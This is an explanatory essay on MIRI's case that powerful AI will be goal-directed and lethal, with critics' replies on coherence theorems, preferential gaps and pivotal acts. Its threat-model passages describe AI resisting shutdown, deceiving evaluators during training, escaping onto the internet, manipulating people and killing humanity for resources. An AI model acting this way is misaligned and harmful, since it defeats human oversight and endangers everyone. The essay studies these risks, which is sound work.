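# MIRI's Argument That Powerful AI Will Be Goal-Directed and Dangerous

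## What MIRI claims and the ideas it starts from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at every kind of mental work) and campaigns against building it. MIRI argues that sufficiently powerful AI will tend to pursue goals, and that those goals will be fatal to people unless there are scientific advances that MIRI does not expect to come in time. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend *alignment*.

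According to MIRI's own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and worked until 2018 mainly on the mathematics behind alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research, or anyone else's, would produce results in time. Since 2024 the institute has focused mainly on warning policymakers and the public.

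Yudkowsky is a decision theorist whose blog posts led to the founding of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate has taken place. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a software engineer at Google before joining. MIRI's *Our Team* credits him with most of the institute's technical research agenda.

Three texts by these two men contain the core of the argument. The oldest is Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. It is undated, but he wrote it before February 2019, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo quoted its summary in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and mentioned a recent criticism of it. Yudkowsky asks what we can predict about an advanced AI without knowing its design. The article is cautious and theoretical. He lists loopholes in his own argument and does not discuss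 extinction.

By 2022 the tone had changed. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published that year, is a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will kill everyone. He explains that he had tried several times to write an orderly account and failed, because readers had different grounds for hope and each wanted their own addressed first. He published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because he thought it was slightly better than publishing nothing. Soon afterwards, Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*, his post on the "sharp left turn". It describes the difficulty he considers most central and complains that almost nobody is working on it. He hoped to get new researchers to work on it directly.

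### Four basic concepts

An agent is *goal-directed* when it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about, and does so across many situations. A parent trying to get a baby to sleep will sing, then walk up and down, then drive round the block, changing methods in pursuit of the same outcome. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who laid out the institute's case premise by premise in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), contrasts this with the reflexes of the sphex, a wasp that runs through its routine whatever the effect. In his sense, a system can have goals without consciousness, a model of itself or a separate "goal" component. It may have several goals, and they may change over time. Because the argument doesn't assume that AI has human-style desires, the objection that AI lacks them doesn't refute it.

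*Consequentialist reasoning* is one process that produces such behaviour. It searches possible actions for those whose predicted effects reach a target. Someone locked out of the house thinks of the back window, the neighbour with a spare key and the locksmith, predicts the result of each, and picks the one that will get them inside soonest. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism, so it applies equally to a burglar working out how to break in.

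*Orthogonality* is the claim that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A gifted chemist, for example, can use the same skill to develop vaccines or nerve agents. Because the claim is only about what is possible, it does not imply that any particular AI will have bad goals, but it does imply that making an AI more intelligent will not by itself give it good ones. To conclude that AI is dangerous, MIRI also needs the premise that present training methods do not reliably instil the goals developers want.

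*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same means, such as survival, resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different goals. For example, saving money and staying healthy help both a person who wants to open a bakery and one who wants to sail round the world. The standard statement of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bensinger points out that MIRI's conclusion requires a stronger claim, which he calls *catastrophic* instrumental convergence: killing all humans would serve most goals whenever there is an easy and reliable way to do it. His reasons are that people are potential threats to an AI's plan, and that they use, and are made of, resources that could be used for something else. The bakery and sailing example doesn't establish this stronger claim, since a reason to save money isn't necessarily a reason to rob the neighbours.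 In MIRI's account, the stronger claim holds because the AI would be enormously more powerful than humans and completely indifferent to them.

*AGI Ruin* assumes both orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky tells readers who do not already see why they are true to look for another introduction. MIRI has since written one, *The Problem*, which it put on its website in 2025. Its example is an AI whose task is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way, an attempt to give the AI a different task, and the off switch are all obstacles to that task, just as a wall is, because each makes the ball less likely to reach the top.

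### How the three arguments fit together

The Arbital article gives a reason to expect powerful AI to have goals. In this literature, optimisation means any process that searches for what works better and keeps it, such as training, evolution or an agent correcting its own mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that strong optimisation will remove visibly wasteful behaviour, such as paying for a series of trades that leads back to the starting point. An agent without such waste will look *coherent*, meaning that people watching it will be able to describe it as having consistent beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes. He concludes that people should reason about such an agent as something that steers towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

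*AGI Ruin* adds that nobody can stay safe by keeping their own AI weak, because someone else will eventually build a strong one. Yudkowsky argues that preventing this would take a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He holds that any AI capable of such an act could also kill everyone.

Soares then explains why the careful developer's strong AI would go wrong too. Its good behaviour comes from training at a low level of ability. He predicts that its ability will at some point extend far beyond that training while its good behaviour will not, much as humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants, invented condoms. He argues that many kinds of training push an AI towards accurate and effective thinking, but nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its makers prefer. What the AI optimises for remains, in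 his phrase, "a free parameter", which restates orthogonality as a claim about training.

The three do not all depend on one another. Without the coherence argument, MIRI would lose its most general reason for expecting AIs to have goals, the one that requires no knowledge of how an AI works or what it is for. But MIRI could still expect them for other reasons. In *The Problem*, it argues without using coherence theorems that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-directed behaviour, and that AI companies are trying to produce such behaviour because it is useful. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky warned against any method of building safe AI that would fail catastrophically if the coherence assumption were false.

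Bensinger draws two separate conclusions. Some of his premises imply that the least safety-conscious developers will build a catastrophically dangerous AI. A separate premise, which he describes as much stronger, implies that the most safety-conscious developers will fail too. Only the second conclusion depends on the argument about pivotal acts. If that argument fails, careful developers might be able to make the world safe with weak AI, or with many modest steps instead of one huge one, but careless developers would still be a danger.

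More of MIRI's argument depends on the sharp left turn, the idea that alignment will not keep pace as an AI's abilities grow. If alignment did keep pace, an AI could be coherent, goal-directed and overwhelmingly powerful and still do what its developers meant. The argument would then show only that the choice of goals matters enormously, which hardly anyone disputes. MIRI could still reply that alignment can only keep pace if it was there to begin with, and *The Problem* describes today's training as changing surface behaviour without deeply instilling any goal. But that is a claim about existing systems, so researchers can test it.

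### What "AGI Ruin" asserts

Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that completed a world-saving task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof of safety, or an AI that shares human values exactly. Soares adopts the same standard and calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly. He also rejects the argument that the stakes are high enough to justify the work even if the chance of extinction is tiny, and he thinks the chance is very large.

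*AGI Ruin* predicts that developers with the techniques they actually have will not achieve even a significant chance of leaving survivors. This is a bold prediction because it sets such a low bar for success. A method with a one-in-three risk of killing everyone would be horrifying to use, but its existence would refute the claim.

Yudkowsky's claim is about what people can do in practice. He writes that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives the example of the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades, even though networks with many layers train badly with it. A much simpler rule (keep the number if it is positive, otherwise output zero) works far better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. He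 expects the first attempt at aligning a dangerous AI to rely on the equivalents of the sigmoid. Soares is, if anything, milder about the science. He considers alignment a normal scientific problem, about as hard as others humanity has solved, and is pessimistic because too few people are working on the hard parts. Evidence about how quickly the methods are improving, and whether they work on stronger systems, therefore bears directly on both men's position, while a demonstration that alignment is possible in principle would not change it.

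MIRI's current position is just as stark. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. This is the book's central claim, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. *The Problem*, by MIRI's research leaders, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) renews the call for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The emphasis has shifted since 2022. MIRI now campaigns for something close to a worldwide stop to hardware and software progress, which Yudkowsky did not then treat as a real option. He wrote that without such a stop, restraint by the leading developers would only gain time.

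### One critical try

Most of the lethality, according to Yudkowsky, comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try" (item 3 of the list). He argues that above some level of ability, an unaligned AI can kill everyone. His examples include an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines, and one that can manipulate people as if they were machinery and has any channel to them at all. Developers can watch a less capable system fail, find out why and try again, but a bad failure above that level would leave no one to try again. There is also a deadline, because Yudkowsky expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thinks either the single try or the deadline alone would be a threat to humanity.

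Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). His first disagreement is that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He notes that researchers can already experiment on small-scale models of alignment failures, and that they have standards for understanding the inside of a neural network that they know they do not yet meet. He thinks alignment differs from ordinary engineering because nothing forces anyone to solve it, since a company can build valuable products without doing so and press ahead. He concludes that having one critical try makes the institutional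 problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

The charge of sliding is a little unfair to item 3 as Yudkowsky wrote it, because he grants there that weaker systems can yield "all sorts of information". The charge fits *The Problem* better. MIRI writes there that we will face many problems on the first critical try with "no prior experience solving the problem on weaker systems", because these problems do not naturally appear in AI that is *passively safe*, meaning too weak to do great damage whatever its goals. MIRI compares this to testing a candidate for high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows he is being watched. He will play nicely, so the tester will learn nothing.

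The analogy works for a candidate who is good at pretending. MIRI reports in the same document that the first AIs to notice they are in training and plot to deceive their evaluators do it rather badly, and it warns observers not to be reassured by this. The warning is reasonable, but researchers can see and survive a clumsy attempt at deception, and they can start learning from it before the critical try, when an AI is strong enough that they could not recover from a failure. The real disagreement between Christiano and MIRI is over how much of what researchers learn this way would still hold for an AI that deceives well.

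## Whether strong optimisation makes an AI act like a utility maximiser

An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that chooses as if it gave each outcome a fixed number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The agent need not calculate these numbers. A coherent agent's behaviour fits this description, and Yudkowsky's Arbital article explains step by step why strong optimisation should produce such an agent.

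### From waste to coherence

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi to the preferred city each time. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller takes three taxis and ends up back there, $150 poorer. No ranking fits these preferences, because Berkeley would have to rank above itself. The trip is also a *dominated strategy*, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The traveller could have stayed in Berkeley and kept the money.

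Yudkowsky acknowledges that the example assumes the traveller has a consistent desire for money, even though their desires about cities are inconsistent. Without that assumption, it isn't obvious what should change. Each ride was worth $50 to the traveller at the time, so they could remove the conflict by no longer caring about the money.

His other example is a simplified version of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices on which many people are inconsistent.

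| Gamble | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 2A | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2B | 0% | 9% | 91% |

Most people offered the first pair choose 1A, and most offered the second choose 2B. Let u stand for utility, and set u($0) = 0. Preferring 1A then requires u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M). Preferring 2B requires 0.09 × u($5M) > 0.1 × u($1M), and dividing both sides by 0.1 gives u($1M) < 0.9 × u($5M), so no utility function can satisfy both preferences.

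Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can lose a person money. Suppose a switch decides whether someone gets 2A or 2B, and it starts at A. The person pays a penny to move it to B. Two ten-sided dice, rolled one after the other, then determine the result, with 2A paying out on 90 to 99 and 2B on 91 to 99. If the first die shows a 9, the person now faces the choice between 1A and 1B, a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. If the first die shows anything else, neither option pays out and the person has lost the first penny. Either way, the person would have done better to leave the switch alone. Someone who foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first, and would then lose nothing despite having the same preferences. This fits Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about how agents appear, but it means inconsistent preferences don't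 always lead to waste.

He then argues that optimisation will remove such behaviour where the waste is easy to see. The agent may notice that it has paid two cents for nothing. Its programmers may not want to pay for circular taxi rides, even if the agent no longer cares about the fares. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, would favour a version that stayed at home, and so would natural selection. This can happen without anyone knowing a theory of rationality, as long as the particular losses count as losses.

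Yudkowsky does not expect perfect coherence, because it would take too much computing power. For example, an AI might give a low probability to a difficult theorem, then a higher probability to the theorem and a lemma both being true, because the mention of the lemma helped it see a proof. This is incoherent, since two claims cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone. So he makes a weaker claim, that people will not be able to name in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimised agent. He reasons that if a person can predict a flaw with little effort, the agent can also find and remove it with little effort, and will have reason to do so if the flaw is big enough to matter.

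The article lists several ways this could fail. Some kind of optimisation might produce a very capable agent without removing a particular incoherence. Some incoherences might not harm the agent, so there would be no pressure to remove them. There may also be a better theory of decision-making than expected utility, and Yudkowsky thinks humanity has not been around long enough to rule one out. He also notes that the argument assumes we should reason about an agent as if it had no flaws when we cannot name any.

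Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, reads the article as an argument with exceptions and adds some of his own. Training can't cover every situation, so an agent may behave incoherently in unfamiliar ones. Developers may accept some incoherence to save computing power. They may even want it, as in Peter Eckersley's proposal that an AI unsure about morality should pick a moral theory at random for each decision. Dai doubts that these exceptions are stable. Training on a wide enough range of situations might produce an agent that maximises utility everywhere, and developers who chose a wasteful design would lose out to competitors.

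The argument also needs the premise that the AIs that matter will have been strongly and generally optimised. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons, either of which would be enough: the practical ways of making a very capable agent involve such optimisation, and an agent that avoided it would then optimise itself. They describe one exception, an AI that developers make by applying a lot of computing power to known algorithms and then prevent from modifying itself or building other agents. A reader on Arbital doubted that most capable agents would be highly optimised. According to a commenter elsewhere, Yudkowsky gave the premise a probability of 75%, but neither the Arbital nor the LessWrong copy of the article gives a figure.

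It is also unclear what counts as optimised. The standard algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map is already highly optimised for that job. Modern AI training fits both sides of the distinction, since developers apply huge amounts of computing power to fairly well-known algorithms that are themselves strong optimisers.

### Coherence without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that an agent can be perfectly coherent without pursuing goals. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the world. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises the function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the robot in fact takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot gets the top score at every moment, so nobody can trick it into doing worse by this measure, even though it isn't trying to bring anything about.

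Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI because of what they want AI to do, but he objects to deriving this from mathematics. He points out that in a world without chance, expected utility theory requires little more than transitivity, meaning that an agent which chooses X over Y and Y over Z also chooses X over Z. An AI that is dangerous in our world would presumably be dangerous in that one too, and it is hard to see how such a modest requirement could make it dangerous.

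Ngo, whose post quotes the Arbital summary, considered what an agent's preferences could be about. If they are about the state of the world at a single moment, the taxi loop looks irrational, but so do some ordinary ambitions. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough evidence to tell whether that has happened. If preferences can be about whole histories, the ambition makes sense, but so does the loop, because the traveller might simply like going round it. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since they are at least a little older each time. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence as a predictor and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

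Dai proposed repairing the argument by treating two histories as the same outcome whenever no optimisation process in our world is likely to favour one over the other. Nothing that trains or selects an AI favours one exact sequence of twitches over another, so this rules out a utility function that singles out one such sequence. A similar reply is that if developers grade an AI on later results during training, running in circles will score badly, and the AI will have no chance to develop a preference for particular histories.

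These replies are good reasons to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but they depend mostly on facts about how people train AI. Once an AI cares about outcomes, coherence helps to describe how it will pursue them efficiently. The mathematics doesn't show that an AI will care about outcomes in the first place, so the argument loses the generality that made it attractive.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes such a connection in terms of probability. She argues that although any behaviour *could* be coherent, not all behaviours are equally likely. The relevant test is whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has. For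 example, two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle the argument.

Grace's AI example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function for which this was ideal. But if the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. It would probably change in an unsurprising direction. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve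 than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. The assistant would also stop working against itself, so she expects it to become more goal-directed on average.

She says nobody knows how strong this force is. People still give inconsistent answers to the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The force might not arise at all within an agent that has nothing like preferences, though competition and the preferences of its makers could have a similar effect. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds some pressure towards coherence and, arguably, towards goals, but only in AI that is already minimally goal-directed.

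Examples of capable systems don't establish how strongly optimisation pushes an AI towards coherence. Google is far more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees, yet it is probably harder now to describe everything it does as the pursuit of one aim. That doesn't make it incoherent in Arbital's sense, because a company can have many aims without paying for circular trades. Chess programs have a clear objective and play better than any human, but ordinary ones are coherent only in their choice of moves and don't try to seize more computing power to improve their game. To test Arbital's thesis, a researcher would have to predict a particular harmful inconsistency and then see whether it disappeared as optimisation increased. Asking an AI to rank outcomes could show whether its stated preferences are circular, but not whether it would keep making losing trades because of them once it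 could notice the loss.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which are said to show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

In the best-known result in this area, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences over *lotteries* satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

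- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it strictly prefers X to Y, then for any probability p above 0 and below 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better.
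- *Continuity*: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse. Both mixtures must give X and Z probabilities above zero.

The Allais choices violate independence, and the taxi loop violates transitivity. But the theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, is about them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. To show that an agent that avoids waste must satisfy the axioms, a defender needs *money pumps*, arguments that an agent that breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. These arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

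Thornley concentrates on completeness, which rules out *preferential gaps*. A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them becomes slightly better or worse. For example, a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gains a dollar.

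In the standard money pump for completeness, A is the egg plus a dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between each of them and B. At the first choice it can keep A or move on. If it moves on, it chooses between B and A-minus. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may move on, and since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it may then take A-minus, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had kept A.

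But its preferences don't require it to choose A-minus. Thornley suggests that such an agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A-minus and take B. This policy protects it from every money pump for completeness.

The policy also never makes the agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, because strict preferences are transitive, and an agent that saw this choice coming would have kept X.

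A defender of the theorems replied online that completeness was easy to supply. Wherever an agent had no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction completed a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would object. The defender then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies but does not fit expected utility. Thornley replied that an agent with the preferences over A, A-minus and B could be arbitrarily powerful. He only partly met the challenge, because he did not describe a realistic system that behaves this way, but the theorem still does not cover such an agent.

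Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for all four axioms, objected that at the second choice the agent has no reason to care that A was once available. Thornley answered that he is predicting what AI might do, not saying what rationality requires. That seems right as a prediction about behaviour. If designers or training can produce an agent that remembers what it has turned down, it will avoid the loss whether or not its reasons are rational. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

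Other readers pointed out that the policy gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down A for B, it behaves as if it preferred B to A-minus. Thornley accepts this, but says the agent would have to turn down a great many options before it behaved as if its preferences were complete, and this might take a very long time or never happen. A stronger version of the objection is that in a world full of chance events and unexpected trades, an agent must complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley replies that the agent can plan for chance events it knows about. It may still end up worse off than if it had chosen differently, but so may an agent with complete preferences. He has since become less sure that an advanced AI would know its future trades, and now allows that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences.

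Arbital's cautious thesis holds up better after this exchange than the "coherence theorems" do. An outsider could detect a preferential gap by watching a run of choices. Offered A or B, the agent takes A. It then agrees to trade A for B, but refuses to trade B for A plus a dollar. The first two choices indicate that it strictly prefers neither option, and the refusal shows that it isn't indifferent between them. This would be a visible departure from expected utility that leaves the agent no worse off, one of the loopholes Yudkowsky had already allowed for. The exchange defeats the stronger inference that a capable agent must become an expected utility maximiser to stop wasting what it values.

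Thornley hopes to use these gaps to build AI that lets people shut it down. MIRI tried to find a formula for such an agent in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, but failed. Thornley blames the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. He proves that useful agents with complete and transitive preferences will often prefer either that the shutdown button is pressed or that it isn't, which gives them a motive to interfere. An agent that was merely indifferent would start to prefer one option as soon as it became slightly better. An agent with a gap between shutting down and carrying on could still have no preference when one of them came with a small bonus, and so no reason to make even a small sacrifice to influence the button.

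Thornley does not claim that ordinary training will produce an agent with incomplete preferences. Developers would have to create the gaps in its preferences deliberately. MIRI doubts that present methods can reliably instil any chosen pattern of preferences, and Thornley's argument about completeness does not resolve that doubt. He also warns that AI which doesn't maximise expected utility can still be dangerous.

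## Whether the tasks that matter most require dangerous thinking

The mathematics of coherence does not show that a powerful AI will have goals. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to expect dangerous AI, based on the job people will need it to do. The steps below use his numbering.

4. Other groups will be able to build lethal AI soon after the first group can.
5. A weak AI does nothing to stop them.
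6. Someone therefore has to use AI to carry out a pivotal act.
7. No AI that is passively safe is strong enough for a pivotal act.
8. The abilities that let an AI solve the problems people give it also let it solve problems they would rather it didn't.
9. The builders must therefore run a system that could kill everyone, and rely on its design to prevent that.

### Stopping the other developers

In item 4, Yudkowsky notes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He therefore expects weaker and weaker groups, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, to become able to build lethal AI. Restraint by the leading developers would only delay this unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

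Item 4 was always a forecast about politics, and MIRI is now trying to make it false by campaigning for something close to such a halt. If governments imposed and enforced a halt, nobody would need an AI to carry out a pivotal act, because the halt would serve the same purpose. Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* leaves room for this, mentioning "some other way to pause" AI development as an alternative to a pivotal act. The halt would have to be long. Yudkowsky doesn't expect today's researchers to solve alignment on paper during the halt, and wants humanity to augment human intelligence before trying again. The other five steps now serve mainly to explain why MIRI sees no good alternative to a halt.

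In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that harmlessness is easy to achieve and not worth much. A sponge is passively safe, he says, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", which he considers a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop anyone else from destroying the world. He tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many clever proposals fail, he says, because the system is either too weak for the task or no longer easy to align. He does not propose actually burning the GPUs, since an AI would have to send tiny machines through a very complicated world to find every chip, which would be needlessly hard to do safely. He also thinks that every known pivotal act is too far outside acceptable politics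 to discuss openly.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that the idea of a pivotal act seems misguided. He thinks aligned AI can lower the risk through many contributions, none of them decisive. It can advance alignment research, show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, an AI that finds and fixes security flaws leaves fewer computers for a hostile AI to take over.

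Yudkowsky judges a contribution by whether it would stop the last careless developer, and no modest contribution would. Christiano asks whether it makes disaster less likely while people work on a lasting solution. Christiano's standard is better for judging a single step, but together the steps must eventually end the danger, since even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never goes away.

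Christiano also objects to Yudkowsky's examples on political grounds. Many of them require a company to gain overwhelming power and then use it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. He argues that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks traditional political influence is a more likely route to such a policy. He admits that success would be unusual by historical standards, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route. MIRI has since moved closer to his position by turning to policymakers, though it has not become optimistic.

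The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the idea two months before Yudkowsky's list came out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects carry on, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first developer should therefore use its AI to shut the others down by force. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will have surprising abilities it can show influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

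He adds that the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and these people will struggle to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with each other. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their physical safety and race harder. Critch thinks humanity should have hardware-destroying tools for emergencies, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

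One reader answered that people favour pivotal acts because they don't believe anyone can persuade the United Nations or any similar body to act, not because they are committing a fallacy. The reader added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch's next post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), recommends spreading the change over many acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

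### Whether a weaker AI could do enough

A weak pivotal act would have to be a task that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, that would prevent every other AGI from destroying the world, and that people can't already do without the AI. Yudkowsky says nobody has found such an act because none exists. He argues that people can't stop other AI developers now because those developers are about as capable as they are. To stop them, people would need a system that can work out things people were nowhere near working out themselves.

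He then argues that nobody can confine such a system's abilities to their intended use. An AI that could design machines to destroy every GPU could also design machines to destroy people, just as any algorithm that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. He compares running it to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

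An AI that is able to do harm won't necessarily aim to, so items 8 and 9 don't by themselves imply that it will do harm. They imply that its safety would have to come from its aims rather than from limits on its abilities. Bensinger gives a reason to worry about those aims. He argues that original scientific work takes relentless focus, because a mind has to spend most of its effort on the tiny share of questions that bear on the problem. If an AI has to be that strategic about its own thoughts, he expects it to be much harder to keep it from being strategic about the outside world. This link between difficult tasks and dangerous thinking is an empirical claim about how AI will come to do science.

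An AI also couldn't practice these tasks by failing at them repeatedly. In item 11, Yudkowsky points out that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) would cost too much, and that developers would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to apply its abilities to tasks far beyond anything it had trained on.

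Christiano thinks early AI will probably do impressive engineering by training on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large projects. He expects many people to work on these projects at first and AI to increasingly run them. A commenter on his post doubted that this answers Yudkowsky's item 11. The commenter read Yudkowsky as arguing that an AI trained on weak tasks will either be too weak to build nanotechnology or will have learned general intelligence, in which case it will kill people once they give it the larger job.

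Large human projects give Christiano's picture some support. No single engineer can design an airliner, so companies divide the work into parts that other people can test. But somebody has to decide what the parts are for and notice when they don't fit. As AI takes over that coordination from people, it will do the kind of planning that worries MIRI.

In his most important reply, Christiano says he expects AI to help research in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he thinks it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He grants that this doesn't solve the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AI will. But if he is right, AI would shorten the time needed to solve alignment as well as the time left to do it.

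### Checking a plan nobody could have written

In item 30 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," Yudkowsky argues that people could not use a dangerous AI safely by inspecting its plan before carrying it out. He reasons that a pivotal plan is useful because the AI knows something about the world that people don't, so people cannot work out everything the plan will do. He adds that they could not guarantee they had foreseen every effect of a plan even if it came from an untrustworthy human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

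Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than coming up with it.

Mathematics has since provided an extreme example. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard for computers to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Apparently no human had understood the proof at that point. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The next month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends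 an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

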